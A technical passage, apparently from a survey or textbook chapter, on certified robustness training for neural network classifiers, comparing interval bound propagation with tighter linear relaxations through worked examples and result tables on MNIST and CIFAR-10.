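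The choice $\nu_k = -c$ corresponds to merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of logits, a refinement that Gowal and colleagues use. Suppose the correct class has logit $3 + h$ and the rival has logit $h$, with $h$ between 0 and 2. The margin is always 3. Bounding the logits separately gives a lower bound of only 3 − 2 = 1, because it takes $h = 0$ for the correct class and $h = 2$ for the rival. Subtracting first cancels $h$ and gives the correct margin of 3.

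In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) take a middle course between setting the multipliers to zero and fully optimising them, by training a second network to predict them from the classifier's activations. A poor prediction loosens the bound but cannot make it invalid, so the second network needs no guarantee of its own. Their baseline fixes all the multipliers at zero, which is interval propagation without the merged last layer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, certified error was 72.21% with zero multipliers and 70.79% with the best learned ones. The two bounds can differ widely on a fixed network, but the difference here is small, probably because each classifier had adapted to the bound it was trained on.

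Gowal and colleagues took this further by putting the savings from IBP into larger networks, up to 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Their training loss mixes the ordinary loss with the bound:

$$\kappa\,L(f_\theta(x),y) + (1-\kappa)\,L(\hat z_{\text{worst}},y)$$

The vector $\hat z_{\text{worst}}$ has the same role as −$J$. In the basic version, the correct class's logit is set to its lower bound and every other logit to its upper bound. Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. Then κ falls slowly to ½ while ε rises to its target. Gowal and colleagues report that without such a schedule, IBP is difficult to optimise and gives unstable results.

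## Tightness: why the bound loosens as layers are added

Certified training depends on a dual bound that stays close to the true minimum margin, which tends to get harder as a network gets deeper. A linear relaxation such as Wong and Kolter's loosens at unstable neurons, and every extra ReLU layer can contain more of them. Interval bound propagation loosens even in layers without ReLUs, because it ignores how positive and negative weights in successive layers cancel.

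### Three parts of the gap between bound and attack

Let $m^*$ be the true minimum margin over the box. Let $p^*$ be the optimum of the triangle linear program when linear programming also supplies the ranges of the hidden units. The distance between the margin an attack finds and the dual bound $J$ then has three parts, none of which can be negative:

$$m(x_{\text{adv}})-J \;=\; \underbrace{\big(m(x_{\text{adv}})-m^*\big)}_{\text{attack}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(m^*-p^*\big)}_{\text{relaxation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(p^*-J\big)}_{\text{multipliers}}$$

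The small examples above show these parts separately. In the two-input network, the relaxation accounts for the whole distance between a good attack and $J$, because the linear program gives no tighter bound than $J$. For the margin ReLU($x$), the multipliers account for the whole distance. If an attack on the two-input network gets stuck where both units are off, the attack part of the distance is 2.

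Salman and colleagues measured all three parts on MNIST, using an exact solver to find the true robust error. They trained the network in the table, which has two hidden layers of 100 units, on Wong and Kolter's bound at each radius. The last three columns are differences between the error rates, in percentage points.

| ε | PGD error | Exact error | Optimal linear program | Fixed-slope dual | Attack part | Relaxation part | Multiplier part |
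|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% | 1.06 | 2.79 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% | 2.48 | 1.17 | 4.17 |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% | 2.56 | 0.32 | 6.68 |

The gap is much larger for an adversarially trained network of the same shape. At ε = 0.1, PGD caused 15.86% error, while the fixed-slope dual gave an upper bound of 71.34%. Solving the linear program optimally lowered that bound to 61.59%. The exact solver hit its one-hour limit on some images, so it could only place the true error between 16.25% and 34.37%. The relaxation therefore accounts for at least 27 of the 55 points between attack and bound, and the multipliers account for about 10.

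Depth directly affects the relaxation and multiplier parts, because both bounds are built layer by layer and errors in one layer carry over to the next. An attack evaluates the real network at a real input, so it accumulates no such errors. A deeper network might still be harder to attack for other reasons. Salman and colleagues ran the exact solver only on networks with one or two hidden layers, so their results cannot show whether it is.

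### Unstable neurons and false instability

The last term of $J$ is a sum of penalties for unstable neurons across all the hidden layers, so each new layer can add as many penalties as it has units. A layer whose units are all stable adds none, and the slopes at unstable units also shrink the signal ν as it passes back to earlier layers. Depth therefore creates more places where the bound can loosen, but how much it loosens depends on the weights and the radius.

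Loose ranges in early layers loosen the bound further, and Salman and colleagues warn that this can be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

In the two-input example, the hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Suppose a second hidden layer uses this sum, so the algorithm needs a range for it.

- For the lower bound, the backward pass sends −1 to each unit, the slope halves both signals, and the first layer's weights combine them into (−1, 0) at the inputs. The ν values are negative, so there is no charge for the ceilings, and the bound is −1.
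- For the upper bound, all the signs are reversed. The inputs contribute 1 and each ceiling another 1, which gives 3.

The computed range is [−1, 3] instead of [0, 2]. The lower end is negative because the fixed slope lets a relaxed ReLU output fall below zero. At the input (−1, 0), both pre-ReLU values are −1, and each relaxed output can be −½.

Now let one unit of the second layer be $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2)$. This unit is never off, so it passes its input on unchanged and needs no relaxation. But its computed range spans zero, so the algorithm wrongly treats it as unstable (false instability).

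To see what it costs, add a second unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2+2)$, and let the margin be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2+2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2)-1.5$$

Both units are always on, so the sums cancel and the margin is 0.5 for every input in the box. The algorithm computes a range of [1, 5] for the new unit and correctly treats it as always on. It wrongly treats the other unit as unstable and gives it a slope of 3/(3 + 1) = ¾, so only three quarters of $h_1+h_2$ cancels. The remaining quarter lowers the bound by ¼ at the inputs, and the intercept of the unit's upper linear bound lowers it by another ¾. This gives $J = 0.5 - 0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$, so the algorithm cannot certify the input even though its margin is constant over the box.

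Better multipliers in the first layer would prevent this error, since α = 0 gives a lower bound of exactly 0 on $h_1+h_2$. Interval arithmetic gives the range [0, 4], so its lower bound is also correct. Other stable units are still classified as unstable even with optimal linear-programming bounds. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.5-h_1-h_2)$ is also always on, since its input is at least 0.5, but the linear program's best lower bound on that input is −0.5.

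Perfect ranges would not remove all the looseness either. Salman and colleagues point out that in networks with several hidden layers, the triangles still include points outside the smallest convex set containing the network's real values. The triangles relax each unit separately, so they lose some of the relations between units in the same layer.

The number of unstable units depends on the radius ε. Wong and Kolter plotted the true outputs and their relaxation for random networks with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. At ε = 0.05 the two were nearly the same. At ε = 0.25 the relaxation was much larger, because more units were unstable and the triangle used to relax each one was larger.

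### Lost cancellation in interval bounds

Interval bound propagation can be loose without any unstable neurons. The simplest case is a network of $L$ linear layers with no ReLUs, where $L$ now stands for the number of layers. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare the smallest correct output interval with the one that IBP computes. Both have the same centre, and their radii are

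$$r_{\text{exact}} = \big|W_L\cdots W_1\big|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_L|\cdots|W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1$$

where $|\cdot|$ replaces every entry of a matrix with its absolute value and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The only difference is whether the absolute values come after the multiplication or before it. Each entry of $W_L\cdots W_1$ is a sum over all paths from one input to one output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Positive and negative paths partly cancel in the exact radius, but IBP adds up their absolute values.

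The tightness τ is the ratio $r_{\text{exact}}/r_{\text{IBP}}$ for a given output. (This is not the multiplier τ in the derivation of the dual.) A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its interval is much wider than the exact one.

The first layer of the two-input example has the weight matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Applying the linear layer once to $(x_1, x_2)$ gives $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and applying it again gives $2x_1$ and $2x_2$. If each input lies between −1 and 1, the exact range of each output after two layers is [−2, 2]. IBP uses only the ranges of the two intermediate values, which are also [−2, 2]. It returns [−4, 4] because it treats the values as if both could reach 2 at the same time.

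The pattern continues because $W^2 = 2I$, while $|W|^2 = 2|W|$. Each additional pair of layers doubles the exact radius but quadruples the IBP radius, so $\tau = 2^{-\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$.

| Layers | Exact radius | IBP radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 1/32 |

Wong and Kolter's dual bound is exact on this network at every depth, because there are no ReLUs to relax and the backward pass multiplies the weight matrices together before taking any absolute values. For the margin ReLU($x$), however, IBP is exact and the fixed-slope dual is not. A bound can therefore be loose because of unstable neurons but not lost cancellation, or vice versa. In the three-part split, lost cancellation comes entirely from the multipliers, because IBP is the dual bound with the multipliers between hidden layers set to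 zero.

IBP also loses cancellation when a network shrinks its signals. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study recurrent networks, which apply an update to the same internal state at every step, so that a long input acts much like a deep network. One of their examples has two state variables and the update matrix

$$U = 0.6\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

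which rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 85% of its length. With an input between −ε and ε at every step, the state never moves further than about 4.7ε from zero. The radius that IBP computes after $t$ steps is $2.5\,\varepsilon(1.2^t-1)$, which is already 93ε after 20 steps and grows without limit. An upright box around a rotated box has to be larger than the original, and this enlargement compounds from step to step. Numerical analysts have known the problem since the 1960s as the wrapping effect.

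One remedy is to bound several layers together so that their weights can cancel. In *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training*, Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2019) do this for blocks of a linear layer, a ReLU and another linear layer. They replace the ReLU with a fixed switch for each unit, which is on if the unit's upper bound is at least zero. The block is then linear, so they can multiply its matrices before taking absolute values. Chaining such blocks gave intervals orders of magnitude narrower than IBP's, which suggests that lost cancellation accounts for much of IBP's looseness in ReLU networks too.

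However, their bounds are not certificates, because the proof covers only the average over random Gaussian weights and the bounds can fail for individual networks. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ ranges from 0 to 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Both units have positive upper bounds, so the method replaces the sum with $x - x$ and returns the range [0, 0].

### Tightness of random networks

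The repeated matrix was chosen by hand, but random weights behave similarly. If the contributions of $N$ paths have random signs, their sum typically grows like $\sqrt N$, while the sum of their absolute values grows like $N$. A network with $L$ weight layers and $n$ units in each hidden layer has $n^{L-1}$ paths between any input and any output. This suggests that τ should fall as a power of the width and exponentially with the depth.

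Mao and colleagues prove both results for linear networks with independent Gaussian weights. They define τ here as the expected exact radius divided by the expected IBP radius. With two layers and a hidden width of $n$, each input reaches each output by $n$ paths. If the weights have variance 1, the expected absolute value of one path is 2/π, so IBP's radius is proportional to $2n/\pi$. The expected absolute value of the sum is only about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. The exact ratio is

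$$\tau(n)=\frac{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac n2\big)}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. At width 500, τ is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is roughly 18 times too wide after just two layers.

For deeper networks, Mao and colleagues group the layers in pairs and obtain

$$\tau\;\le\;\tau(n_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$$

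where $n_{\min}$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. At width 500 this gives at most 0.003 for four layers and less than one in a million for ten. The true decline should be steeper still, since the pairing ignores any cancellation between one pair and the next. By the path count, a wide network loses about one factor of $\tau(n)$ per hidden layer.

Adding width loosens the bound far less than adding depth. Doubling the width from 500 to 1,000 units lowers the two-layer τ from 0.056 to 0.040, whereas adding two more layers of 500 units multiplies the limit by another 0.056. Mao and colleagues formalised all their theoretical results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

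Rescaling the initial weights does not tighten the bound, because it changes both radii by the same factor. It can also hide the looseness, since an interval of reasonable size may still be much wider than the true range. Mao and colleagues tested an initialisation designed to keep the size of the IBP intervals constant from layer to layer. As they added layers, the IBP loss fell slightly while τ still fell exponentially.

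The exact output range of a ReLU network is hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues modify the definition of τ. They use a box so small that no unit switches on or off inside it, and compare how fast the two radii grow with the size of the box. This local τ ignores unstable neurons and measures only lost cancellation. They checked it against an exact solver on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST. The relative error was at most 0.5% up to a radius of 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

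For wide two-layer ReLU networks, τ is provably about √2 times its value for a linear network, because a random ReLU unit is off half of the time and only about $n/2$ paths remain. Simulations gave a factor of 1.417 for fully connected networks and 1.423 for convolutional ones. On deeper convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, τ at initialisation fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as in the linear case. These results describe networks before training, and training with IBP raises τ considerably.

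Wong and Kolter saw the effect earlier in one of their random networks with four hidden layers of 100 units. At ε = 0.05, the true range of the first output was 1.81 to 1.85. Bounding one layer at a time gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47, about 600 times too wide. The path count predicts a factor of about 1,000 if half the units in each layer are off, so the error is roughly as large as random signs would produce. Their dual relaxation followed the true range closely on the same network.

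### How much an optimal linear program recovers

Looseness that comes from poor multipliers is avoidable in principle, because a solver can find the best ones. To measure how much this would help, Salman and colleagues solved a linear program for each end of every hidden unit's range, used the results to build the triangles for the next layer, and then solved one more program for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

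No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a tighter bound than this procedure. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and it applies to Wong and Kolter's bound, IBP, and the Lagrangian dual of Dvijotham and colleagues.

To compare networks, they searched for the largest radius at which each method could certify an image and the smallest radius at which PGD could find an adversarial example. The percentage gap is the difference between these radii divided by the PGD radius. For example, if PGD succeeds at 0.10 and the certificate holds up to 0.06, the gap is 40%. The table gives the median gap over ten MNIST images for fully connected networks with 100 units per layer.

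| Training | 2 hidden layers: fixed-slope dual | 2 hidden layers: optimal linear program | 9 hidden layers: fixed-slope dual | 9 hidden layers: optimal linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 46% | 64% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 36% | 33% | 75% | 64% |
| Certified | 25% | 21% | 30% | 26% |

The optimal linear program closed only a small part of the gap at either depth. For the adversarially trained networks, it still left a gap of 64% at nine layers, nearly twice the 33% at two. Most of this increase came from a fall in the average radius that the linear program could certify, from 0.044 to 0.025, while the average PGD radius rose only from 0.081 to 0.095. With nine layers of 500 units, the optimal linear program left a gap of 79% for adversarial training.

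The evidence is limited, though, because only ten images were tested per network. The nine-layer networks are also larger, so size may explain some of the difference. PGD may have missed some closer adversarial examples, in which case part of the gap comes from the weakness of the attack and not from the looseness of the bound.

In convolutional networks, extra layers do not always loosen the relaxation, at least over the small range of depths that Salman and colleagues tested. They compared a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers to one with four convolutional layers and a wider fully connected layer. With ordinary training, the gap under the optimal linear program rose from 55% to 79%. With adversarial training, it only rose from 35.9% to 36.3%.

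Getting past the barrier requires a relaxation that covers more than a single ReLU's input and output. The semidefinite bound of Raghunathan and colleagues does this, which is why it could certify the two-input example when the linear program could not. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a method that needs less computation. It still treats one neuron at a time, but relaxes each ReLU together with the linear function that feeds it, so the constraints involve the neuron's separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum.

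In the two-input example, two such constraints are

$$h_1\le 1+x_2, \qquad h_2\le 1-x_2$$

Both hold throughout the box because $x_1$ never exceeds 1. Adding them gives $h_1+h_2\le 2$, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the exact minimum. On a standard set of benchmark networks, a fast algorithm based on constraints of this kind verified more than even an optimal linear program with triangles did.

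The barrier matters much less for networks trained on the bound itself. In the table, certified training has the smallest gap at both depths, and its gap grows by only about five percentage points from two hidden layers to nine. A likely reason is that this training leaves few units unstable. In Wong and Kolter's robustly trained MNIST classifier, only a small number of units in each of the three hidden layers were unstable. In the last hidden layer, almost none were unstable and about 90% were always off.

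## Over-regularisation: what minimising a loose bound does to a classifier

Training on an upper bound can lower the loss by making the network more robust, which reduces the true worst-case loss, or by making it easier to bound, which only brings the bound closer to the true value. The usual explanation for the low clean accuracy of certifiably trained networks is that the bound is loose, so training on it restricts the weights more than robustness requires. Much of this explanation is correct, but it suggests that looser bounds should produce worse networks, and IBP, the loosest bound in common use, often produces the best ones at large radii.

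### Lowering the bound without becoming more robust

In the two-input example, the margin is $2.5 - h_1 - h_2$ and its true minimum is 0.5. Suppose training removes $h_2$ by setting its output weight to zero. The new margin, $2.5 - h_1$, still has a minimum of 0.5, at (1, 1), so the network is as robust on this input as before. But the dual bound rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the interval bound from −1.5 to 0.5, because both bounds are exact with a single hidden unit.

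The worst-case loss therefore stays at 0.47, while the certified loss falls from 0.97 (dual bound) or 1.70 (intervals) to 0.47. However, the network no longer responds to $x_1 - x_2$, which it may need to classify other inputs.

Wong and colleagues describe this pressure as regularisation, the general name for penalties that restrict a network's weights. For a two-layer ReLU network, they single out the term

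$$\varepsilon\,\|W_1 D_1 W_2\|_1$$

where $D_1$ contains the dual network's slope for each hidden unit. This is the pixel term of $J$. Penalties on absolute values tend to push many entries to exactly zero. Wong and colleagues report that many filters and weights in their trained networks did become zero, even in large networks, which left much of the capacity unused.

Some of this penalty is unavoidable. If no unit is unstable, the penalty equals the most an attacker can gain by perturbing the pixels, and a robust network has to keep that gain small relative to the margin. Only the part of the penalty that comes from relaxing unstable units is excessive.

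Their CIFAR-10 results fit the idea of unused capacity, at least at the larger radius. They compared a small network with a deeper, wider one that had more than eleven times as many parameters. The larger network raised certified accuracy from 47.3% to 53.4% at ε = 2/255, but at 8/255 it lowered certified accuracy from 20.8% to 16.6% and clean accuracy from 27.8% to 19.4%.

As a remedy, Wong and colleagues train a cascade of networks, each handling only the images that earlier ones could not certify. For a residual network at 2/255, this raised certified accuracy from 53.9% to 63.6%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 68.3% to 64.1%.

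### What exact interval bounds require of the weights

For IBP, Mao and colleagues work out what "easy to bound" means in a two-layer linear network. Each hidden unit $k$ provides one path from input $j$ to output $i$, with weight $W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}$. IBP is exact for every input box (τ = 1) if and only if, for each input and output, all of these paths have the same sign:

$$W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}\ge 0\;\text{ for all }k \qquad\text{or}\qquad W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}\le 0\;\text{ for all }k$$

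No paths cancel in such a network, so IBP does not loosen the bound by ignoring cancellation. Networks with only non-negative weights meet this condition, as do some others.

The condition limits what the network can compute. Take any two inputs $j, j'$ and two outputs $i, i'$, and suppose that none of the weights involved is zero. The four paths through a single hidden unit have the product

$$\big(W^{(2)}_{ik}\,W^{(2)}_{i'k}\,W^{(1)}_{kj}\,W^{(1)}_{kj'}\big)^2 > 0$$

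Each entry of the combined matrix $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$ has the same sign as its paths, so the four corresponding entries must also have a positive product, and any three of their signs determine the fourth. In a $d\times d$ matrix, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others, which leaves only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs free, or 19 out of 100 for $d = 10$.

In effect, every output must respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or its exact reverse. If one output rises with two features, another may fall with both, but none may rise with one and fall with the other. Adding layers makes the condition stricter because more paths must agree in sign.

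Mao and colleagues also prove that IBP training pushes linear networks towards larger τ, although the proof needs strong assumptions. Let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the average cross-entropy loss computed from the IBP bounds, so that $R(0)$ is the ordinary loss. The result is

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta\big(R(\varepsilon)-R(0)\big),\;\nabla_\theta\,\tau\big\rangle\;\le\;0$$

A small gradient step that reduces the extra loss due to the perturbation therefore does not reduce τ, to first order. The proof assumes that:

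- no input value exceeds 1 in size;
- τ is positive, varies smoothly with the weights and is the same for every input and output;
- a change in the weights has a much smaller proportional effect on the exact radii than on the IBP radii.

The theorem applies if the exact radii change at most $1/(1+4M)$ times as fast as the IBP radii, where $M$ is the largest total sensitivity of any output to the inputs. For $M = 1$, that is a fifth as fast. The theorem leaves out the gradient of $R(0)$, which is part of the training loss and could push τ down, so whether τ rises in practice has to be tested experimentally.

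### Tightness and accuracy on one network

Mao and colleagues used IBP, PGD and SABR to train a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box inside the allowed region. Tightness τ rose with the radius to 0.98 under IBP and SABR but barely changed under PGD. The regularisation needed for high tightness severely reduced clean accuracy. It also reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, but from 0.01 upwards the tighter networks had higher certified accuracy.

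Mao and colleagues also compared five training methods on the same four-layer convolutional network, again on CIFAR-10. COLT trains on a linear relaxation without interval bounds, and IBP-R adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training. The starred accuracies come from other papers, so differences in training details may affect them.

| Method | ε | τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
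| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4%* | 60.7%* |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2%* | 62.0%* |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7%* | 26.7%* |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4%* | 27.9%* |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

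At both radii, clean accuracy falls as τ rises. At 2/255, IBP has the tightest bounds but the lowest certified accuracy, while at 8/255 the two methods with τ above 0.9 have the highest certified accuracy. IBP can rank last at 2/255 despite its tight bounds because Mao and colleagues certify with a complete verifier, not with IBP.

These methods differ in more than tightness, so the table alone cannot show that high tightness lowers accuracy. Varying SABR's box size gives more direct evidence because it changes only one setting. SABR is the same as IBP when the box fills the whole allowed region, and it becomes PGD training when the box shrinks to a point. On a seven-layer network at 2/255, shrinking the box sharply reduced τ and improved both clean and certified accuracy, until τ fell below 0.5 at 40% of the full radius. At 2/255, then, full IBP training makes the network tighter than certification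 requires.

### The paradox of certified training

If IBP restricts networks so heavily, a tighter bound should train better ones. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested this with five relaxations:

- IBP and the fixed-slope dual are the bounds of Gowal and colleagues and of Wong and Kolter.
- hBox replaces each unstable ReLU with an interval and treats the rest of the network exactly.
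- CROWN has the same upper line as the fixed-slope dual, but the slope of its lower line is either 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller region.
- CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the ranges of the hidden units and CROWN for the final bound.

To rank the relaxations by tightness, they applied each one to the same ordinarily trained MNIST network and measured the area under the resulting curve of certified accuracy against radius. This score differs from τ. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training on each relaxation.

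| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous in the weights | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fixed-slope dual | 3.00 | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so with the best weights for IBP it would certify at least as many images. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Gradient descent must be finding worse weights when it trains on hBox.

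Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the bounds, which a single ReLU can illustrate. Let the margin be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, where $x$ is between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a weight. For any $w$ between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN also gives 1 if $w \le 0$, but above zero it switches to its other lower line for the ReLU and gives $w$. At $w = 0.01$, the CROWN bound is only 0.01. Lowering $w$ to zero would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump and points towards larger $w$.

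The fixed-slope dual has no jump, but its lower bound is $(1+w^2)/2$, a curve that dips to 0.5 at $w = 0$. Even one hidden unit makes this bound quadratic in the weight, while the IBP bound consists of straight pieces. Jovanović and colleagues call the general problem sensitivity. They move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. With IBP and hBox, the degree stays at 1 however deep the network is. With the fixed-slope dual and CROWN, in a network with $H$ hidden layers of $M$ units each, it can be as high as

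$$2\cdot 3^{H-1}M^{H}$$

With 100 units per layer, this limit is 200 for one hidden layer, 60,000 for two and 18 million for three. These are worst cases, and a high degree does not necessarily produce many local optima. Still, the growth suggests that extra layers can make a tight bound harder to optimise as well as looser.

Lee, Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* by following the loss during training. On CIFAR-10, they increased ε gradually from 0 to 8/255. The fixed-slope dual started with a much lower loss than IBP (0.85 against 1.64) but finished with a slightly higher test error (73.9% against 73.2%). Its loss varied much more along the gradient direction, and successive gradients were often poorly aligned.

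Their theory connects this to the linear function of the input that each relaxation uses to bound the margin. If the slopes of this function change quickly with the weights, the gradient of the loss can change quickly too. IBP bounds each margin by a constant, so its slopes are always zero.

### Small radii and ℓ2 perturbations

The paradox depends on the radius. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately tested strong perturbations, whereas Lee and colleagues trained a shallow CIFAR-10 network at five radii. The table also includes Lee and colleagues' own method, which is like CROWN-IBP except that it adjusts the lower slopes with one gradient step per bound. The step sets most of the slopes to zero, which smooths the loss and tightens the bound.

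| ε | IBP: clean / certified accuracy | Fixed-slope dual: clean / certified accuracy | Method of Lee and colleagues: clean / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 62.0% / 44.6% | 71.2% / 51.5% | 68.5% / 50.6% |
| 4/255 | 53.6% / 37.2% | 59.2% / 38.1% | 57.5% / 38.5% |
| 6/255 | 47.2% / 31.2% | 50.8% / 31.0% | 49.8% / 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 44.3% / 29.1% | 43.2% / 27.0% | 44.0% / 30.3% |
| 16/255 | 32.9% / 21.7% | 24.9% / 17.9% | 34.1% / 22.1% |

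At a radius of 2/255, the fixed-slope dual beats IBP by 9 points in clean accuracy and 7 in certified accuracy. By the time the radius reaches 6/255, IBP has higher certified accuracy, and by 8/255 it also has higher clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues' method has the highest certified accuracy at every radius except the smallest, which supports their view that both tightness and smoothness matter.

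Each of these networks was certified with the bound used to train it, so the figures could partly reflect differences between the certificates. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used AutoAttack, which does not depend on certificates, and also found that the fixed-slope dual gives the best certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. For ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the Euclidean norm of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel, they found that the fixed-slope dual was the best relaxation on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the IBP methods were the worst.

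Unstable neurons are a likely reason for the effect of the radius. At small ε there are few of them, so the fixed-slope dual is almost exact and its slopes change less between weight updates, while IBP still loses cancellation. For ℓ2 perturbations, IBP is also at a disadvantage because it encloses the perturbation ball in a box, whose corners lie far outside the ball in high dimensions.

### Smoothing the loss of a tight bound

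If jumps and rough loss surfaces cause the paradox, removing them should let tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big]$$

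If the original loss does not grow too fast, the smoothed loss is provably infinitely differentiable. Too small a value of σ leaves bad local minima in place, while too large a value flattens the good ones as well.

Their first algorithm, PGPE, estimates the gradient from loss values alone. It draws random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and moves the weights towards lower loss. In the single-ReLU example at $w = 0.01$, with σ = 0.1, almost half of the sampled weights fall below zero, where the CROWN bound is 1. PGPE can therefore detect that lowering $w$ helps, which the ordinary gradient cannot show.

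Balauca and colleagues trained a three-layer network with PGPE, starting from adversarially trained weights, and certified every network with the same complete verifier. The table gives certified accuracy for IBP and DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
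| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With ordinary gradients, IBP gives the best result in all four settings, so the paradox does not come merely from certifying each network with its own relaxation. With PGPE, DeepPoly gives the best result in all four. This reversal is good evidence for the optimisation explanation, but IBP with ordinary gradients still has the best result overall at the two larger radii. PGPE is also a weak optimiser for networks with many weights, because it samples only a few random directions per update.

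The second algorithm, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), is up to 40 times faster. It averages the ordinary gradients at a few random perturbations of the weights, and two samples were enough. RGS does not fully solve the problem of jumps. In the single-ReLU example, the gradient of the CROWN bound is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so the average still points the wrong way.

RGS nevertheless raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training from 53.2% to 54.9% and its clean accuracy from 65.4% to 67.9% on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. MTL-IBP, a leading method that combines an attack loss with an IBP loss, reached 53.8% certified and 67.0% clean accuracy on the same network.

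Most of the advantage over IBP was present without smoothing. Plain IBP certified 45.4% on this five-layer network, almost eight points less than DeepPoly with ordinary gradients. On the three-layer network, IBP was one point ahead. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks, but these two networks also differ in size and other details, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

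The main obstacle to using deeper networks is the amount of computation required. Balauca and colleagues could not run DeepPoly training on the seven-layer network that most leading methods use. On that network, MTL-IBP reaches 63.2% certified and 78.8% clean accuracy. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2025 method by Koller and colleagues that propagates tighter sets than boxes. But in June 2026, Melis and colleagues wrote that IBP was at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

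### How far looseness explains the loss of accuracy

"The bound is loose, therefore accuracy falls" combines several claims, and they are not equally well supported.

The bound is loose for an untrained network but much less so for a trained one. On the four-layer network, tightness τ was 0.803 after IBP training at 2/255 and 0.977 at 8/255. Accuracy therefore falls as training tightens the bound, and a network can lose accuracy even if its final bound is not loose.

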